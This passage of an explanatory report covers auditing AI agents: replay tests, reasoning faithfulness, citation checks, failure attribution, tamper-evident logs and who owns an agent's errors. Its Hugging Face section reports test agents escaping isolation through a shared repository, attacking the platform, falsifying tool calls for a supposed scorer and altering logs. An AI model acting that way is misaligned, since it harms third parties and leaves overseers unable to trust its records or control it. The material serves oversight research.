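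The analyst also has to decide what to put in the note's place. Deleting it shortens the text the model reads, which could itself affect the model's behaviour. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe several alternatives. Applied to the exposure run, the analyst could:

- correct the rate in the note to 1.10;
- replace the note with an irrelevant one of the same length;
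- keep the rate of 1.00 but present it as coming from the bank's rate table, to see whether the agent trusts that source more;
- insert the old note into a run that went well.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applied the deletion test to agents that search for documents. Its software removed one of the ten documents a search had returned, kept everything before that step identical, and replayed the rest of the run. It repeated this for every document at every search step. The study concluded that a document's usefulness on its own does not predict how much it contributes to a multi-step search.

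Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that restarting from an early step also gives the agent a new chance at every later step. If the analyst restarts the exposure run at the loan query, the agent may happen to check the rate table this time, and the loan query will look like a cause although nothing was wrong with it. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still clearly changes the outcome.

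Two causes can also work together. The exposure was wrong because the note was old and because the agent did not check it against the table. Removing either cause would have prevented the error, so testing them separately would assign each 100% of the responsibility. Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each step contributes across all combinations of the others. In an artificial run with two equally responsible steps, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45, a total of 0.89 compared with the correct 0.91. Shah checked the method only on artificial runs whose causes were known in advance.

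### What limits a replay

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so one replay of each kind is not enough. Engineers can turn this randomness off in some models, but Shah notes that outputs from models on a provider's servers still vary slightly because of rounding and the way the provider groups requests. A model on the analyst's own computer, with a fixed starting point for its random numbers, can repeat a run exactly.

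A system restored from a saved state may not behave as it did in the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a language model. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and the differences disappeared once the researchers restored that too. An analyst who only compared the copies with one another would have missed the problem, so an unedited replay should be checked against the original run. The final result was the same every time in this experiment, and the researchers did not test whether such differences would change a language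 model's behaviour.

Outside data changes as well. If the analyst replays the run a month later, the rate table will no longer contain 1.10 unless the bank has kept the old version. The provider may also have withdrawn the model. The analyst could use its successor, but the replay would then show how a different agent handles the old note.

Some actions must not be repeated in a replay. If an auditor replayed the clerk's €12,400 payment from the earlier example 40 times with the real payment tool, the manufacturer would send out €496,000. The auditor therefore has to use a simulated bank, and the result depends on how well the simulation imitates the real bank. Shah used only simulated tools and left real tools with lasting effects out of scope.

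Replay also takes a lot of computation. Testing each of 50 steps with 20 replays of each kind would take 2,000 partial runs. The analyst can reduce that number by using the provenance graph to start with the few items that went into the wrong figure.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the trace may include it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* classes this reasoning as self-reported, because the model wrote it and it is not an observation of the computation behind the answer. It therefore may not accurately explain why the agent acted.

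Researchers usually test such reasoning by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it when its answer follows the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Anthropic, reasoning models mentioned the hint in as few as 25% of these cases for some kinds of hint.

In many of these tests, the hints were in the user's message, but an agent gets much of its information from tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared hints from these two sources in 15 openly available models. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model sees material that suggests the user's political views. The researchers put the same material either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and varied its form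 from a plain summary of the user's views to raw data such as browser history. They left out cases in which the model had taken a firm position without any hint.

The researchers then counted how often the reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer, among answers that matched the user's views. For all 15 models, this happened less often when the material came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when it was raw. The gap between user message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points. A model judged the reasoning, and a second judge gave higher rates for every model but found the same main pattern.

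These were questions of opinion, so the percentages may not apply to exchange rates. But the bank's agent got the old rate from a memory read rather than from the user's message, which is the less favourable case in this experiment. The analyst should not rule out the note as a cause just because the agent's reasoning does not mention it.

Stated reasoning can still affect what an agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two small models on pairs of file histories that differed in which version of a file was locked. When the researchers swapped the written reasoning between the two histories in a pair, the models changed which files they moved, so in that setting the reasoning helped produce the action.

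Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found that models can reach decisions that contradict their own reasoning. Wang had models play poker in a simulator that provides a correct action for every situation. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from its stated decision in only 0.7% of cases, and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4%. But in about a third of Haiku's interpretable errors, the model had estimated the situation correctly and restated the right rule, then reached a decision that contradicted the rule. An auditor can therefore trust an agent's statement of what it is about to do more than the reasons it gives.

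A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI research on how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Both are indirect measures of monitorability, but the paper concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

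If the agent's reasoning in the exposure run mentioned "the saved rate of 1.00", that would be a good lead, and the analyst should test the note first.

### Citations that do not support their claims

A citation in an agent's report is another self-reported link, but an auditor can check it without replaying anything, by opening the source and comparing it with the claim.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked the citations in research reports by 14 models. The links generally worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider scored lowest on factual accuracy, meaning whether the page supported the claim. Accuracy fell further when the models searched more, while the other two measures stayed stable. A program that only tests whether links work would have missed most of the faulty citations.

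Error rates vary a great deal between tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two. In a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks, the cited page supported the claim in 78% of cases for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark drawn from real use, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two scores measure different things, so they don't show that citations got worse. At 94%, about six of every 100 cited claims would not be supported by their sources.

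A citation that passes the check may still not be where the agent got the claim, since the agent could have written the sentence first and found a matching page later.

### Finding the agent or step that caused a failure

When several agents work together for dozens of steps, companies would like a model to read the trace and identify the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset for testing this. Each failed run is labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

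The first methods found the right step in 25.5% of runs in one part of the dataset and 8.8% in the other. *AgenTracer* later trained a small model on failures created by replay and by inserting errors. On Who&When, the model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18%.

Newer general models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these scores:

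| Model | Short runs: right agent | Short runs: right step | Long runs: right agent | Long runs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The short runs average nine steps and the long ones 29. The scores for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that only 28 long runs were tested, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between the scores for identifying the agent and those for identifying the step is more informative. A company could use such a model to decide which agent's trace to examine first, but on long runs the model will usually name the wrong step.

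The labels do not always identify a step that caused the failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined failed runs by customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In three groups of runs where agents mostly failed by giving up, a rule that always picked the last step, whatever the run contained, matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. When they used replay to look for a step that had made success impossible, they found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In the rest, the agent had stopped too early, and the label marked the point where it gave up. The share of failures with a step that made success impossible varied widely between tests, reaching 87.4% on one set of telecoms tasks.

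Many runs also contain more than one mistake. In *TRAIL* (2025), another benchmark, annotators mark every error in a trace. Naagarajan and Streif count several errors in 81.1% of its 143 traces, with an average of four. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several defensible explanations, and that models do well when a test allows for this.

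Researchers can avoid disputed labels by creating the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error, so the decisive step is known. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested one method on both kinds of failure in the same agent system, Magentic-One. The method found the decisive step in 80.9% of the runs with inserted errors and 31.0% of those with natural ones. Differences in task and run length may explain part of the gap.

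Guo and colleagues also show why a provenance graph alone may not identify which step caused an error. In their example, a program correctly finds that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy. The link between the two steps is correct, but the second agent used its source incorrectly. When the researchers gave a model only the links between steps, its accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +3.5 points. Adding a check of how each agent had used its sources raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points.

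*ReplayRCA* uses no labels. Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to choose one step in each of the 62 failed runs and replace the agent's action there. They then replayed each run with the replacement and, for comparison, with the original action. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, though the differences between models were too small to rank them. In one run, most models rewrote an email, and the agent then succeeded in five of five replays, compared with one of five without the change. Another model instead changed a refund in the step just before the email. Every replay with that change failed, while three of five with the original refund succeeded.

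A successful repair is strong evidence that the run could still have been corrected at that step, but the original mistake may have happened at a different one. In the exposure run, an analyst could get the right figure by making the agent check the rate table just before the calculation, even though the original mistake was saving a rate without a date.

### What an auditor could conclude about the payment

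The clerk's agent paid €12,400 to an account number from an email, but the supplier file listed a different one. If the log is complete, the auditor can state as fact that the agent opened the email, passed that account number to the payment tool and never opened the supplier file.

Suppose the agent told the clerk that the supplier had changed its bank details. The auditor can report that the agent gave this reason but should not treat it as the explanation, because the agent may have copied the number and supplied the reason afterwards.

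To help decide between the two, the auditor could replay the run with a simulated bank and show the agent both account numbers before it pays. If the agent stops and asks the clerk in 19 of 20 replays, it probably overlooked the mismatch the first time. If it still pays the emailed account in most replays, it tends to trust an email over the firm's own file, and the manufacturer would need to change more than the order in which the agent looks things up. Either way, the auditor should report the number of replays and what was simulated, because the finding is an estimate of how the agent behaves in that situation.

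## Whether an agent's records are complete and unaltered

An auditor can state that the clerk's agent never opened the supplier file only if the log is complete and nobody has tampered with it. The log of the €12,400 payment could be wrong in four ways:

- The agent did open the supplier file, but the software never logged that step.
- The entry for the payment was false when the software wrote it. It contains the account number from the supplier file, although the agent paid the account in the email.
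- The entry was correct at first, but someone later changed the account number.
- Someone deleted the entry for the email search.

Engineers have good methods for detecting changes to a stored log and deletions from it. Steps the software never recorded and entries that were false when written are harder to find, because the stored log is still as the software wrote it.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

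A hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit of an account number produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, the hash stored with each record also depends on the previous hash:

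h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash stored with the record. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). The payment is the fifth of the run's six tool calls, so h(5) = H(h(4), r(5)) and h(6) = H(h(5), r(6)). If someone changes the account number in r(5), an auditor who recalculates the chain will get an h(5) that differs from the stored one. Replacing the stored h(5) as well only moves the mismatch to h(6). Deleting r(5) also causes a mismatch at h(6).

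However, a forger who controls the whole file can recalculate every hash from h(5) onwards and produce a consistent chain. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, therefore signs the latest hash at intervals or deposits it with a separate trusted service, which is called anchoring. If the manufacturer had anchored h(6) at the end of the run, the final hash of a rewritten log would not match it. Entries made since the last anchor could still be altered without detection. *AuthGuard-R* suggests that a high-risk system could anchor after every privileged action, and a low-risk simulator only at the end of each mission.

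Anchoring also reveals whether someone has cut off the end of a log. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) published software that recalculates a chain from its starting value and reports the first mismatch. They write that this check can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail, but it can rule out truncation only if the auditor knows what the last hash should be. A log without its last ten entries is still a consistent chain, so the auditor would need an outside anchor, which Ojewale and colleagues describe as optional.

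To check one record against the final hash of a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every later step, which is slow in a large log and may expose other people's data. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. With eight records, this takes three rounds of pairing. To show that record 5 belongs to the log, the operator supplies the record and three hashes: the hash of record 6, the combined hash of records 7 and 8, and the combined hash of records 1 to 4. The auditor hashes record 5, combines the result with each of the three hashes in order, and compares the final hash with the root.

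Each further round doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so 20 rounds are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records. With about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, an operator can therefore prove that one record belongs to a log of a million. The manufacturer could use this method to prove to the supplier that a payment entry is in its log without disclosing any other entry, but could not use it to prove that the log has no gaps. The auditor also needs to get the root from somewhere the log's operator cannot rewrite it.

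### Signatures, write-once storage and attested hardware

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows that the key holder signed exactly this content, so its value depends on who controls the key. An agent with access to the key could sign a false entry. A company that signs its own log could rewrite the log and sign it again, and an outsider would notice only by comparing the new version with an older copy or anchor.

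Write-once storage does not allow a record to be overwritten or deleted before a set date. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, gives each decision a sequence number and a place in a hash chain. The operator can copy the latest hash to write-once storage or to a transparency log, which only accepts additions and which outsiders can check.

A permanent record can conflict with a duty to erase personal data. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers hashes of the content instead of the encrypted content, so the operator can erase the content and the chain can still be checked. The software logs the erasure as a new entry. An auditor could still confirm that the system had allowed a payment, but could no longer read its details. *From Agent Traces to Trust* warns that removing private material can also remove what a verifier needs.

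These methods protect a log after a program has written it, but someone could modify the program so that it leaves out payments above €10,000, for example. Hardware attestation addresses this risk. According to *AI Identity* (2026), some processors have a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that protects the code and data inside it. The hardware can prove to a remote checker which code is running there. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that this works even though the checker cannot inspect the machine directly.

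*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system whose attestation report covers the agent's code, the language model, the user's input and the result. An auditor could use the report to confirm which model and software produced a result. But *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an attested agent can still acquire new tools unnoticed, and that attesting each execution does not create a tamper-evident trail across several agents.

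| Protection | Step never logged | Entry false when written | Entry changed later | Entry deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle tree with an outside anchor | No | No | Detects it | Detects it |
| Signature on each entry | No | No, but shows whose key signed it | Detects it, unless the forger has the key | Only if the entries are also numbered or chained |
| Write-once storage | No | No | Prevents it until the set date | Prevents it until the set date |
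| Hardware attestation | Detects a modified logging program | Detects a modified logging program | No, once the entry leaves the protected area | No, once the entry leaves the protected area |
| Comparison with an independent outside record | Detects it if the other system recorded the step | Detects it if the records differ | Detects it if the records differ | Detects it if the other system recorded the step |

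None of the first four protections ensures that an entry is accurate when it is written. If the log contains the supplier file's account number but the agent paid the one in the email, the software will hash the false entry, sign it and store it permanently. An auditor who checks the hash and signature will find nothing wrong. Attestation can show that the expected program wrote the entry, but even an unmodified program will record false information if it receives it.

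### How many systems protect their traces

*From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes between traces that are merely logged, tamper-evident traces and attested traces. The published descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems it reviewed do not report tamper-evidence or attestation. An outsider can trust a trace from such a system only as far as they trust the company that holds it. This is enough for programmers debugging their own agent, but not for an outside audit. The survey covers 71 works found by following citations from 15 starting points, so it could have missed protected systems, and published descriptions may omit features that a system has.

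A second comparison, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that only two of the approaches it surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. It credits Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail with strong protection, but notes that the trail follows the life of a model, including its fine-tuning and deployment, and does not cover an agent's tool calls, retries and hand-offs.

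Checking and recording an agent's tool calls seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues report a test of Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-chained records. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. For the six calls in the payment run, the total delay would be about 50 milliseconds.

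Researchers have proposed several other protected systems, though these designs are not evidence of what companies use. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines tamper-evident trails with anchors on a blockchain. *VET Your Agent* (2025) presents verifiable traces and uses a trading agent as its prototype.

### Steps that never reach the log

Nian and colleagues suggest that software may need to mark the beginning and end of each phase of a run, to help an auditor tell a skipped check from an unrecorded one. If the log showed the start of a supplier check but not its end, the auditor would at least know that something was missing.

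A log's completeness is also hard to measure, because the log doesn't show what is missing. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* says there is no agreed measure. It suggests running agents in a test system that records everything, then measuring how much of that record also appears in the ordinary log.

A stricter approach is to prevent the agent from acting without leaving a record. *Proof of Execution* (2026) argues that the trace is complete if the agent can act only through a component that records its actions, and only that component has the credentials to carry them out. The manufacturer's agent would then have no bank password and would send its request to a gateway, which would log the payment and make it. This protection would fail if the clerk had saved the password in a file that the agent could read.

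A log of tool calls misses some important events. For example, when a conversation grows too long for the language model, the software may replace part of it with a summary, a step called compaction. Suppose the clerk had told the agent never to pay a new account without asking, and the summary left this out. The log would show the payment but not that the agent had lost the instruction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes making a hash-chained record whenever information moves from one part of the system to another, including during compaction and hand-offs between agents. For compaction, the record would list which instructions the summary kept or dropped and include a hash of the full conversation.

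If nobody logged a step, later analysis can recover only a little information about it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent, but only 22% to 24% when the researchers removed all agent identifiers. The signal must be in place before anything goes wrong, and it cannot show whether an agent made a payment.

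### Comparing the trace with an outside record

Suppose the manufacturer's agent uses an online payment service. The agent's trace for March lists 412 calls and the service's own log lists 415. As in a bank's reconciliation, someone has to explain the three extra calls. Staff match the two logs using an identifier that the software attaches to each request, and find three different causes:

- The agent's software sent one request just before midnight on 28 February, and the service received it on 1 March. The trace lists it under February.
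- One request timed out, so the software sent it again but logged only the second attempt. The service had received both, and staff need to check whether it paid twice.
- One call has no entry in the trace at all. Either another program used the same password or the agent's log is incomplete.

As with the bank's loans, equal totals would not have been enough, because a missing call and an invented one cancel out in the count. Staff also need to compare the contents, which would catch the false payment entry because the bank statement would show the account number from the email, while the trace would show the one from the supplier file.

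*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) uses a similar comparison to check what an agent tells its user. The software that runs the tools issues a signed receipt for each call, and a checking program compares the receipts with the agent's claims. This can detect an invented call, an omitted call or a wrong result, such as a claim of five search results when the receipt records three. But an auditor will still need the outside service's log to find a fault in the software that issues the receipts.

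Two records are independent only if the agent cannot write to both. If it had administrator access to the payment service, it could alter the service's log to match its own. Even without that access, some fields in the service's log may repeat what the agent sent. The amount and account number on a bank statement are good evidence because they describe the money the bank moved. A payment reference such as "approved by clerk" is only text that the agent supplied, so finding it in both records does not show that a clerk approved the payment.

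Reconciliation can also only check steps that another system recorded. If the agent reads a note in its memory or runs code on the manufacturer's own computer, there may be no outside record to compare. An auditor can therefore often be more confident about what an agent paid or sent than about what it read beforehand.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Three outside researchers tried to reconstruct the agents' behaviour from the records and published their results that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an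 AI safety organisation.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to use a shared software repository as a message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long.

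On the second visit, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected and which covered about 30% of the relevant activity. After they noted this limitation in a draft report, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the board and provided a new set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the first.

To check how complete the records now were, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. The agents found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. The researchers estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The sample was small, and a 95% confidence interval for the share of messages traceable to an exact action runs from about 86% to 97%. Some activity is missing because transcripts ended early or the system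 reset an agent's workspace.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent had seen the current time, such as after it asked the computer for the date. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

Agents had deliberately falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, so those transcripts did not match what had really happened. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their search missed some cases they already knew about, and subtler falsification would have been harder to spot. OpenAI had picked out these agents for their connection with the message board or the attack, so the 7% is not a rate for all the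 tens of thousands of agents in the experiments.

The agents falsified these entries because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts. The investigators found this only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed it. A hash chain would not have exposed the falsification, because the entries were already false when the system recorded them.

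Agents also tried to edit or delete older records. Many altered log files in their own workspaces, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent changing a transcript afterwards, but could not rule it out. Storing hashes of the transcripts where the agents could not reach them would have allowed a firmer answer.

The message board was weaker evidence because the agents could write to the system that stored it. Some agents had administrator access to that system by 13 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out.

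The agents themselves had trouble trusting the board. After some cases of mistaken identity on 13 July, they began to sign messages, and by the end of the day 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had published the key, but nobody had verified the names attached to the keys. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

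Three people could not read all this material in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

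GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked samples by hand but had to rely heavily on its work. Their conclusions about the agents' motives are therefore less certain than a link between a message and a particular action, which a person can look up.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed to address seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards or its internal investigation. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and they had no access to the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it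 removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report mentions.

Tamper-evident storage would not have removed these limits. The investigators went from seeing about 30% of the activity to seeing over 90% because OpenAI invited them back and gave them more transcripts.

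## Who answers for a record, in a bank and behind an agent

A complete and unaltered log of the €12,400 payment would show that the agent paid an account number from an email. The manufacturer would still have to settle who answers for the payment, which can mean three different things:

- *Who caused it?* The agent chose the wrong account number, perhaps because a fraudster had written the email.
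- *Who has to correct it?* The accounts department has to fix the ledger, try to recover the money and pay the supplier.
- *Who bears the consequences?* The manufacturer loses €12,400 unless its bank, its insurer or the seller of the agent has to cover the loss. Someone may also lose a job.

The cause of an error may remain uncertain even after an investigation, and contracts and the law determine who bears the loss. But a firm can decide in advance who must correct errors, and supervisors' rules for banks deal mostly with this duty.

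### How a bank divides the responsibility

The ECB's 2024 guide spreads responsibility for risk data across several roles:

| Role | What it answers for |
|---|---|
| Management body (the board) | The quality of the bank's risk data as a whole |
| One or two named executives on the board | Putting the bank's rules for data into practice |
| Data owners | The accuracy, completeness and timeliness of the data they capture or calculate, and the repair of errors in it |
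| Central data function | Policies for the whole group, and a say in changes that affect the data, such as takeovers and outsourcing |
| Validation function | Independent checks that the whole process works |
| Internal audit | Periodic independent reviews, including reviews of the validation function |

Banks call this arrangement the three lines of defence. The business units that do the work are the first line, control functions such as validation are the second, and internal audit is the third. In the shipping example, lending staff must enter loans on time, the validation team tests whether the bank's checks would catch a late entry, and internal audit examines whether the validation team does its job. Validation staff may work in the same department as the people they check, provided the bank separates their duties.

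The European Savings and Retail Banking Group and UniCredit objected to making named executives responsible, arguing that singling out individuals would weaken the board's shared responsibility and restrict how banks organise themselves. The ECB kept the requirement and tightened it from "at least one" board member to one or two. It had observed that naming someone helped to get the work done and made boards pay attention to data, which many had neglected. It considers the chief risk officer, alone or with the chief financial officer, a pragmatic choice. The rest of the board remains responsible, and in severe cases poor governance can lead to the removal of board members.

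In its 2023 report, the Basel Committee describes a bank whose data owners together cover the whole route from input to output. Anyone who is unsure what a piece of data means asks its owner, who also has to fix quality problems, for example by adding a missing check. The bank measures data quality in each area and uses the results to judge how well that area applies the standards. A committee chaired by the chief executive reviewed progress every month as the bank introduced this system. The Basel Committee says data management and monitoring improved, but gives no figures.

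Another bank in the report created a validation team in its second line of defence. The team reviews how the bank combines and reports its risk, treasury and finance data. It also reviews which measures and reports the bank has included in its BCBS 239 work. This check could reveal that a bank looks compliant only because it left out its worst reports. The Committee attributes the team's success to a mandate agreed between the business lines and the control functions. Such an agreement makes cooperation easier but also gives the business lines a say in what the team may examine.

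### Who owns a calculated figure

The ECB distinguishes the data owner, the function responsible for capturing information in the bank's systems, from the data producer, the employee who enters it. Loan administration owns the shipping group's loan balances, and the employee who entered the €4 million loan a day late is the data producer.

Software calculates the €140 million exposure from other figures. The ECB calls a stored result like this derived data. The bank function responsible for the calculation owns the result but not the inputs.

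The risk department therefore owns the €140 million. If its formula had added the collateral instead of subtracting it, the risk department would have to repair the formula. The late loan also made the €140 million wrong, but loan administration has to correct that error. If risk staff added €4 million to their own total, every other report that draws on the loan system would still be €4 million short. The ECB similarly argues for correcting errors at the source because corrections further down the chain have to be repeated by hand.

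Banks objected that this was too much to expect of data owners. The European Banking Federation and the German Banking Industry Committee said that the route from capture to report is too long and complex for data owners to master alone, since different specialists harmonise and transform the data. The Federation and the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber added that the people who capture data often lack the knowledge to design checks for it. A loan administrator, for instance, may not know how a capital model uses the repayment date.

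The ECB agreed that other roles have to help, and that owners and users should define the quality requirements together and write them into service agreements. But it refused to move ownership away from the source, because then nobody could ensure that errors are corrected there. It added that each owner answers only for a section of the chain, so someone who calculates value at risk, a measure of possible trading losses, does not have to monitor every trade from the moment a trader records it.

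This explanation answers most of the objection, although the final guide still makes data owners responsible "throughout the complete aggregation process". Dividing the chain into sections creates a different problem where two sections meet. In the earlier example, the exchange-rate supplier reversed its quotation. The owner of the rate table stored exactly what the supplier sent, and the risk department's formula was right for the old format. Both could say their own section was correct, yet the exposure was wrong. Their service agreement therefore has to specify the unit and who must announce a change to it.

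### Applying the rule to an agent's figure

The same rule can determine who has to correct the €149 million figure that an agent stored instead of €144 million. The agent calculated the figure but cannot own it, because an owner is a function within the bank that can change procedures and answer to the board. If the risk department runs the agent, the department owns the €149 million figure, but not the loan and collateral figures, which were correct.

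The outdated exchange rate came from a note in the agent's memory. The risk department's agent created the note as new information, so the department owns it too. The owner of the rate table has nothing to fix. To correct the error at its source, risk staff have to deal with the note and stop the agent from relying on old rates.

The bank can assign this work without first identifying the step that caused the failure. The rule is harder to apply when the agent's identity, memory or model is shared with others or controlled by someone else.

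Suppose an analyst lets the agent sign in to the exposure database with the analyst's password, so the database lists the agent's entries under the analyst's name. The risk department still has to correct the €149 million, since the analyst works there. But nobody can tell from the database whether a person or the agent entered the figure, and the analyst may be blamed for something the agent did overnight. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead. The agent would present an access token, a piece of data that proves what a program may do, which would name both the user and the agent.

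If the main agent gets its currency conversion from a sub-agent run by another company, the risk department still owns the exposure. It also has to answer for the converted €55 million, because it brought that figure into the bank, but it cannot fix the other company's software. The ECB expects a bank's validation function to oversee outsourced work. To do that here, the bank would need a contract that lets it see the exchange rate used and requires the company to correct errors by a deadline. Without such a contract, the bank has to either check every result itself or stop using the sub-agent.

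Several departments' agents might also share one memory. Suppose the treasury's agent saves a note with a dated exchange rate, the lending department's agent shortens the note and drops the date, and the risk department's agent then uses it. Under the rule for derived data, the lending department owns the shortened note and has to repair it. The bank can identify that owner only if the memory keeps each version with its author. If the agents all overwrite the same text, it would be simpler to name one owner for the whole memory, as the bank does for a database table.

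Finally, a provider might replace the model behind the agent overnight, and the agent might then stop converting dollars. The provider caused the error, but the risk department still has to correct the exposure. It can return to the old model if the provider still offers it, or change the agent's instructions and test them. Staff need a record of the change to find the cause quickly. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a system's identifier should change whenever its model does. The paper also reports that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, the document describing its abilities and risks. A bank that relies on a provider's label therefore depends on the provider to keep it current.

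### Recording who acted, for whom and with what permission

To trace responsibility through such cases, an auditor needs a record of four things. For the clerk's payment, it might look like this:

| What to record | Entry for the payment |
|---|---|
| Which running agent acted | Agent instance 4821, with the model and version |
| Whom it acted for | The clerk, on behalf of the manufacturer |
| What it was allowed to do | Pay suppliers' invoices of up to €15,000 each, until 6 p.m. that day |
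| Which other agents it involved | None |

The model's name is not enough to identify the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that two agents started from the same release share the same hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The hash identifies the release but not which agent made the payment.

Chan and colleagues therefore propose an identifier for each instance, which is roughly one user's session with an AI system. The identifier would link to any instance that created this one and any that it created. In their example, a user's agent makes scam phone calls through several sub-agents, possibly at different providers. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's identifier with its calls, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. But a user could break the link by copying text into a new session by hand. The paper's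 main definition of an instance also leaves out memory, so a bank would still need separate records of the notes its agents share.

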